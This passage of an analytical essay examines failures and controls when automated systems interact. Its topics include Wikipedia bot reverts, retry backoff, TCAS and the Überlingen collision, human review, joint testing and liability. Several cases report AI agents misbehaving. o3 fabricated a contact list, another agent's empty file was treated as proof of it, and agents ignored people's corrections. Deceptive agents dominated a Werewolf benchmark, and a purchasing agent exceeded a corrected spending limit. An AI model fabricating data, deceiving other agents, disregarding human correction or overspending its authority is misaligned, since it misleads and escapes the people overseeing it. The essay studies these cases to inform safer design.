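A more basic problem with the whole collection is that these cases became known because something absurd or alarming happened. Eisen wrote about a book because it was priced in the millions, and reporters visited a parking lot because its neighbours could not sleep. Ordinary afternoons when thousands of trading programs keep prices in line go unreported, so the cases do not show how often interacting systems go wrong.

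Wikipedia is a useful case because it keeps a public record of every edit, including edits nobody noticed. Two research teams studied that record and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied Wikipedia's first ten years, from 2001 to 2010. They identified 1,549 bots and searched for reverts, edits that undo someone's work by restoring an earlier version of an article. Over the decade, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, whereas human editors reverted other people about 3 times each. Among English pairs with any reverts, 46 per cent of bot pairs had reverts in both directions, compared with 9 per cent of human pairs. Successive reverts between bots were typically a month apart, and some exchanges continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues called these exchanges "sterile 'fights'" and thought they probably arose because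 owners had no formal way to coordinate their bots.

The average of 105 is misleading on its own because bots edit far more than people do. Reverts of other bots made up only 0.2 per cent of the English bots' edits, compared with an equivalent figure of 7.9 per cent for people. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the higher count does not mean bots fight more than people.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, questioned whether most of these reverts were fights. Suppose an editor renames an article, and a bot updates a link to point to the new title. Months later another editor restores the original name, and a second bot changes the link back. The page with the link is now as it was before the first bot's edit, so a computer counts the second bot's edit as a revert. But both bots were doing the same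 job, and the only possible disagreement was between the two editors.

The largest episode of this kind came in March 2013, when a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia in 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made unnecessary, and Wikipedia's volunteers had approved the task in advance. The earlier study ended before Addbot's work, but its method would have counted all of these reversals as conflict.

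Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots in the articles of seven language editions of Wikipedia, up to the end of 2016. Half of the reverts undid an edit more than 62 days old. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on the same article. Geiger and Halfaker investigated individual cases through Wikipedia's discussion pages, and used what they learned to sort the rest by the short notes that bots attach to their edits. They checked the sorting by reading random samples of the changes. Two routine tasks, repairing redirects and maintaining links between language editions, accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts.

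No more than 4 per cent of the reverts were conflicts, by their most cautious estimate. When they counted only repeated reverts on the same page within 180 days and excluded known routine work, 3,007 remained, or about 0.5 per cent.

The two studies' figures on reciprocity seem to conflict because they measure different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if each bot had reverted the other anywhere on Wikipedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked for a response on the same article. Two bots that each repair links in hundreds of thousands of articles will probably revert each other eventually, even if they never do so on the same article.

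Some of the conflicts between bots were real. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics using longer links than necessary, and FrescoBot shortened such links. They reversed each other's changes from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. In July 2016 a fault in CyberBot II made it delete references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, CyberBot II deleted them again, and the pair made 396 reverts on 15 pages. Their developers agreed completely about what the bots should do. In every real conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found and resolved the problem.

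Their study has weaknesses too. Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they knew the bots well but also had some interest in the foundation's reputation. The notes attached to edits record what a programmer intended, and CyberBot II's notes still described its edits as rescuing sources while it was removing them. A similar fault in a link-repairing bot could therefore be hidden among the routine work, although the random checks make a large error unlikely.

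On the main question, Geiger and Halfaker have the better evidence, because they examined what the bots were doing as well as how often they undid each other's edits. Part of the earlier study supports them, because Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement involved links between language editions, and believed it had ended after the central database took over those links in 2013.

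Reverts of one bot by another made up 0.5 to 1 per cent of bots' edits to articles. If 0.5 per cent of those reverts were real conflicts, there was about one conflict in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits. At the cautious upper limit of 4 per cent, there was one in every 2,500 to 5,000.

This rate probably does not apply to markets or to the open internet. Wikipedia's bots need approval for each task, their owners have to answer complaints, any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and almost every mistake can be reversed. A pricing program or an AI agent may have none of these protections. The frequency of failures is also a poor measure of total harm when a few failures cause most of it. The flash crash, for example, lasted minutes in a market that had worked tolerably on thousands of other days.

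The bias towards spectacular cases also means that a collection like this one is least likely to include harms that are small, slow and spread over many people. Economists found the higher petrol margins, for example, only through a statistical study of several years of prices, and no individual motorist could have detected them.

The cases also leave out beneficial interactions. *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Together they found 266 flaws, while identical agents working separately found 21.

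## Designing deployments in which several automated systems meet

Anthropic gave a forum to the 45 agents that found so many security flaws. Whoever designs a deployment in which automated systems interact can change what each system may do, when it acts, what it knows about the others and how similar they are, and can decide where people are involved. Each of these choices counters some of the mechanisms that cause unintended interactions but does little about others.

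### Limits on actions

A cap on price, spending or speed restricts how far a feedback loop can run, as a maximum price would have done for the booksellers. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, suggest capping how often an AI agent acts, how much it consumes and how many helper agents run at once. If an agent can start helpers, shutting it down should shut them down too, and each helper should have an expiry time in case the shutdown signal gets lost.

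Chiodo and Müller would go further and require an automatic shutoff, like the safety switch in a house's wiring, that stops a program when its speed, scale or pattern of output suddenly changes. They suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty software traded about $29 million a minute. But thresholds are hard to choose. Knight was one of the largest traders of American shares and normally handled around $20 billion a day, or about $50 million a minute, so a firm-wide limit of $1 million would have blocked its ordinary trading. A better check would have compared the orders leaving Knight's server with the customer orders it had received.

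Chiodo and Müller also argue that one party with a working shutoff is enough to prevent or soften a catastrophe. This was true of the booksellers, because their loop ran through both programs and either could have stopped it, but it isn't true when many systems react to the same event. If sixty equally large data centres respond to the same dip in voltage, one that stays connected keeps only a sixtieth of their combined load on the grid. A shutoff can also cause the problem, as happened when trading firms withdrew in 2010 and when data centres left the grid in Virginia. Before adding a shutoff, a designer should find out what other systems would lose if this one stopped, and whether it could slow down instead.

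Whoever controls a shared resource has to set the limits on its use. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents with a common daily allowance of calls to an outside service. Each agent does best by using the service freely, so the allowance runs out early and all the agents stall, including those that used little. If one owner tells its own agents to hold back, that only leaves more calls for the others. A quota for each agent, or a price per call, removes the advantage of heavy use. In Anthropic's flooded job queue, an agent would have gained nothing by sending 30 requests a second if each agent had been guaranteed one place.

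Whether such limits should be public is disputed. Reid and colleagues want the triggers for system-wide throttling kept secret so that agents cannot learn to exploit them. The Chinese market halts of 2016 support this view, because investors who knew the limit rushed to sell before it was reached. But in Virginia the utility and the data centres ran into trouble partly because neither had adjusted its settings to the other's. It makes sense to keep a limit secret if someone could profit by acting before it is reached, and to publish it if other owners have to adjust their equipment to it.

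### Spreading actions over time

The simplest way to stop many systems from acting at once is to make each wait for a random time. Since 2022, new home chargers for electric cars in Great Britain have had to add a random delay, of up to ten minutes by default, before they start or stop. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each switched on together, demand would jump by 700 megawatts. Spreading the starts over ten minutes would make demand rise by 70 megawatts a minute, which power stations can follow more easily. Demand would still reach 700 megawatts, so the delay would not prevent a shortage.

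Retries after a failure need exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failed attempt. Suppose that 1,000 clients lose their connection to a server at once. The server can complete up to 150 requests a second, but if more arrive, it spends the whole second switching between them and completes none. If every client retries exactly one second after each failure, 1,000 requests arrive every second and none succeeds. Doubling the wait is not enough on its own, because the clients still return together, after two seconds, then four, then eight.

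With exponential backoff, each client retries at a random moment within a time window, and the window doubles after every failure. For simplicity, suppose that all clients finish one window before the next begins. In the first window, of two seconds, about 500 requests arrive each second and fail. In the second, of four seconds, about 250 arrive each second, which is still too many. In the third, of eight seconds, the rate falls to about 125, which the server can handle. Nearly all the clients reconnect within 14 seconds, without any information about how many others there are.

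Engineers built backoff into Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, in the 1970s, and decades of use on networks of every size are good evidence that it works among clients that follow it. A client that doesn't use it gets served sooner, which is why the agents in the flooded queue had no reason to adopt it. Backoff also can't create capacity, so if demand permanently exceeds what the server can provide, clients only wait longer. And a client that has failed eight times may sit idle for minutes after the server has recovered, so designers usually cap the window.

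In markets, Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction. In their example, shopping agents all switch to the cheapest insurer, which then raises its price, so they all move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. A delay slows this cycle and gives people time to notice it, but does not lower the loop gain. Agents that wait can also act on stale information, as Amazon's slow Enactor did, so they should check again before acting.

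### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Delays and caps work without any communication between the systems. Two aircraft on a collision course need more than that, since each has to know which way the other will go. Airliners carry a device for this purpose, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), as a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep them apart. It is one of the best examples of an interaction between automated systems that somebody designed as an interaction. At cruising height it works as follows:

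1. About once a second, each aircraft's unit sends a radio query to the aircraft around it. The reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the time it takes to arrive gives the distance.
2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to find how much time is left. Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 35 seconds.
3. At about 48 seconds the unit warns the pilots of nearby traffic. At about 35 seconds it calculates whether a climb or a descent would leave more vertical space, and tells the pilots which to fly.
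4. It also sends the other aircraft's unit a message that rules out the same direction. The second unit then has to choose the opposite one.
5. If both units choose the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Every aircraft has a different number, so there is never a tie.

The calculation assumes that pilots react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. In the remaining 30 seconds an aircraft moves 750 feet. If two aircraft start at the same altitude and both crews obey, they end up about 1,500 feet apart. If only one crew obeys and the other holds its altitude, the gap is 750 feet. If both descend at the same rate, they remain at the same altitude as each other.

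The last of these happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board, most of them children, and a DHL cargo jet with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet. Their controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens. Maintenance work had disabled a visual conflict warning and his main telephone line, so colleagues in Germany who had seen the danger could not reach him.

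The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL aircraft to descend. The DHL pilots obeyed. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the command to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew continued down. The aircraft collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

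Each TCAS unit had correctly chosen a direction opposite to the other's, but the designers had provided for only two decision-makers, and the controller was a third. His screen did not show what TCAS had advised. The DHL crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the impact, but he was occupied with another aircraft and did not hear them. International rules were not clear enough about which instruction took priority, and the Russian airline's manual treated TCAS as secondary to the controller. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when the other aircraft is moving the wrong way.

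TCAS has a rule for breaking ties that both sides settled in advance, which Chiodo and Müller's two driverless cars lack. Its approach would be hard to copy for AI agents, because TCAS units exchange a few fixed messages with meanings set by an international standard, whereas agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with forms. In their example, a travel assistant passes on an employee's flight request in a sentence, and the booking agent guesses the departure airport and books business class. With a form, the empty fields would make the booking agent stop and ask. Forms prevent fewer errors between organisations, because two companies may mean different things by a field called "deadline".

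Agents also need to know where a piece of information came from. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, might have kept the other agents from taking it as proof.

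### Diversity of models and settings

If systems fail together because they are alike, making them different should help, and the gain can be large. Suppose three reviewing programs each miss one error in ten. A majority vote among them misses ten errors in a hundred if the programs are identical, but fewer than three if their mistakes are independent.

Buying models from different companies may not achieve much independence. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would match only a third of the time. The agents in the AI Village came from different companies, and the false list still spread among them. An organisation can choose its own models, but it usually can't see which ones its customers and suppliers use,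 and they may all have chosen the same popular one.

Varying the settings is cheaper. If data centres in one area disconnected after different numbers of voltage dips, counted over different periods, they would leave the grid in several steps. Agents in a group can also answer a question separately before seeing one another's answers, so that the first answer doesn't influence the rest.

Diversity is harmful where systems have to coordinate. For example, if the collision-avoidance units (TCAS) on two aircraft used different tie-break rules, both aircraft could climb. Designers therefore need common rules for how systems interact, but varied thresholds for when each system gives up, sells or disconnects.

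### Decisions that leave time for people

A person can review an action only if the review takes less time than the harm takes to become irreversible. The available time differs enormously between cases:

| Decision | Time available | What a person can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short-circuited power line | A fraction of a second | Choose the settings beforehand |
| Avoiding another aircraft | About 35 seconds | Follow the system's advice |
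| Reopening a market after a halt | Usually minutes | Look for bad data and missing buyers |
| Judging a missile warning | Minutes | Compare it with independent sensors |
| Confirming a large purchase by an agent | Hours or days, if the contract allows cancellation | Approve or cancel it |

Designers can move a decision down this table by adding a waiting period. Reid and colleagues describe a company that mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 instead of $10,000, and corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected one. A final confirmation would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company withdraw.

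Too many decisions can overwhelm human reviewers even when each one allows enough time for a check. If a hundred agents each ask for approval six times an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, the company needs 20 full-time reviewers. With fewer, they will start approving requests without reading them. If software handles the small, reversible requests and passes only one in twenty to a human, one person can manage. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many reviewers catch. They also insist that reviewers have the power to stop an agent, because a reviewer who can only approve requests is a weak safeguard.

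### Testing systems together

A test of a single system usually holds its surroundings fixed, but in real use the other systems respond to what it does. A Waymo car or an Enactor tested alone would therefore have passed. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group in an isolated copy of its environment, starting with a few agents and adding more. Testers should then deliberately introduce faults, by removing an agent, delaying its replies or giving two agents contradictory results, and see whether the group contains each fault or spreads it.

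The number of runs needed to test agents together rises quickly as more kinds of agent are added. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs, testers need 299 runs. Ten kinds of agent form 45 pairs, so testing every pair this thoroughly takes 13,455 runs, and there are also 120 groups of three to test. Results also go out of date, because a booking agent that passed its test among a handful of competitors may face dozens six months later.

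By 2026 researchers had developed a fair number of evaluations for groups of agents. Anthropic's experiments with conflicting instructions, job queues and shared decisions were among the broadest, but the agents in each group usually ran on the same model. Other evaluations included the GovSim fishing tests and WOLF, a benchmark in which agents play the party game Werewolf and a hidden minority deceives the rest. Reid and colleagues report that the deceivers won 70 per cent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play it. They also cite a study in which one persuasive, hostile agent lowered a debating group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

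Rival companies had rarely tested their own agents against each other. A company can build stand-ins for its competitors' agents, often from copies of its own, but these will reflect its own assumptions. Companies could instead bring their agents to a shared test site. Reid and colleagues say that several groups are developing such sites, and propose that members of a marketplace agree in advance to take part. Companies may hesitate because a realistic joint test could show competitors how their agents negotiate.

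### Knowing which systems are present

Agents need to recognise one another to follow a common rule, and investigators need to know who owns each agent to trace a failure. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. If agents judge a seller by how many others recommend it, one owner's agents can supply all the recommendations. Reid and colleagues therefore propose tying every agent's identity to a verified person or organisation.

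Technical standards for identifying automated systems exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities, and nobody can force owners outside a shared platform to use them. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because everyone who might rely on it has to find out. Recognition doesn't always help the public either. German petrol stations could see exactly who their rivals were and what they charged, which may have helped them keep prices high.

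Reports of earlier failures would also help designers, but Reid and colleagues find them scarce. Public databases mostly collect harms that have already become news, and companies keep quiet about the smaller failures they find in their own systems. Aviation has a much stronger tradition of reporting, but even there the rules can change too late. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. About a hundred people were injured. The international rules on which instruction to follow did not change until after the Überlingen collision 17 months later, in which one crew had again followed the controller and the other TCAS.

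Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important algorithmic systems, describing what each does, where it operates and who controls it. They accept that listing every system is impossible and that companies would object to revealing trade secrets. They would therefore set thresholds for scale, impact and risk, or begin with government systems alone. Large firms would bear most of the cost, while small ones could consult the register without joining it.

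A register would have been useful in Virginia, where a few large companies owned equipment with settings that rarely change. It would not have helped with the booksellers, who were far too small to meet any sensible threshold for registration. It would also work poorly for AI agents, because a new sentence in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour and make its entry wrong. And a register only makes systems visible, so somebody still has to compare the entries and notice that two systems will clash.

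The second proposal is to license companies, their directors or the individuals who build and deploy algorithms. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe development, and an authority could withdraw the licence after serious harm. Chiodo and Müller see no strong reason to limit licensing to risky fields, since it would also reach small developers whom regulators would otherwise never notice.

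Proponents of licensing call the cost relatively low but give no estimate. A professional might have to pass an exam and pay a fee, but the same requirement could lead a bookseller who rents a pricing tool, or a volunteer who writes a Wikipedia bot, to stop or to ignore the law. The exam would also have to cover other people's systems, because a developer can write a sound program and still contribute to a bad joint outcome. Licensing looks more reasonable for those who run exchanges, marketplaces and large fleets of agents, since they can see and limit the systems' combined behaviour.

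### Three international documents from 2026

A framework by Reid and colleagues, commissioned by the Australian government and published in August 2026, sorts deployments by how much authority the agents' owners share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent, as Anthropic did in its experiments, and can impose any control. In the second, several organisations accept the rules of a marketplace or contract, and some controls work only if whoever sets those rules enforces them. In the third, agents meet unknown agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues advise a company in this tier either to restrict its agent to narrow tasks or to treat every other agent as untrustworthy while helping to build common standards. They warn that a company can move into a riskier tier without noticing, for example when customers start sending their own agents to a service designed for people.

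More than 100 contributors from 13 countries wrote a consensus document after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It sets research priorities and lists ten principles for managing agents, such as giving each agent as few permissions as possible and making sure that people can interrupt it. Only one principle specifically addresses failures that arise between agents, and the contributors describe it as among the newest. They ask developers to set rules for how agents delegate work, and deployers to test the resulting group of agents. They make safeguards for the whole system a shared responsibility, which in practice may mean that nobody takes charge of them.

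The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 30 countries support, assesses evidence but does not prescribe controls. According to Reid and colleagues, this second edition considerably expanded the coverage of agents. It found that agents carry particular risks because people have fewer chances to step in, and that interactions between agents add to those risks.

Each of the three documents says either that testing agents one at a time is not enough or that interactions between agents bring further dangers. None of the documents is binding. The Australian framework is the most useful to someone planning a deployment, because it identifies who can apply each control and where nobody can. It deliberately leaves the choice of controls to the organisation, and it does not analyse interactions between two consumers' personal agents. For years to come, agents will often meet older programs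 with fixed rules, such as repricing tools or protective relays. The three documents offer less guidance on these interactions because they are mainly about general-purpose AI.

### Responsibility for a joint outcome

When one company owns all the systems, it is the obvious party to hold responsible, even if none of them was faulty on its own. When there are several owners, the law's usual test of causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action, can fail. Suppose a grid can survive the sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts of demand, and fifteen companies each disconnect 100 megawatts at once. If any one of them had stayed connected, the loss would still have been 1,400 megawatts, so each company can truthfully say that the damage would have happened without it.

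In a similar situation, where two fires merged and either alone would have burned down a house, American courts have held a person who negligently started one of them liable. A company whose settings were reasonable may not have been negligent, so a claimant would have to show that it should have foreseen what others' systems would do. Each published incident makes this easier to show, so a data-centre operator could plausibly claim surprise in July 2024 but could hardly do so after July 2026.

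Some recent laws close part of the gap. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, cover software. They require courts deciding whether software was defective to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it. However, the rules compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a shop that lost money because two pricing programs interacted badly.

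Responsibility can also fall on whoever arranged for the systems to operate together. After the Überlingen collision, a German court held Germany liable to the Russian airline because it had left control of that airspace to a Swiss company without a valid agreement. Germany appealed. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. By analogy, it makes sense to hold the operator of an exchange or an agent marketplace responsible, since it sets the rules and sees the combined traffic. This would give the operator a reason to install limits, but might also lead it to exclude small or unfamiliar participants.

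Reid and colleagues suggest that members of a marketplace agree in advance on how to divide losses, who will arbitrate, and what counts as evidence, and that each member sign a tamper-evident record of what its agents did. These records show who took part, but they can't identify a culprit when many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. On the open internet, the parties have no such contract.

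A compensation fund is another possibility in such cases. Companies that receive oil by sea already pay into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's liability does not cover the damage. A similar fund for automated systems could compensate victims without anyone having to prove which system was to blame. But it would weaken each owner's reason to be careful, unless owners of the riskiest systems had to pay more.
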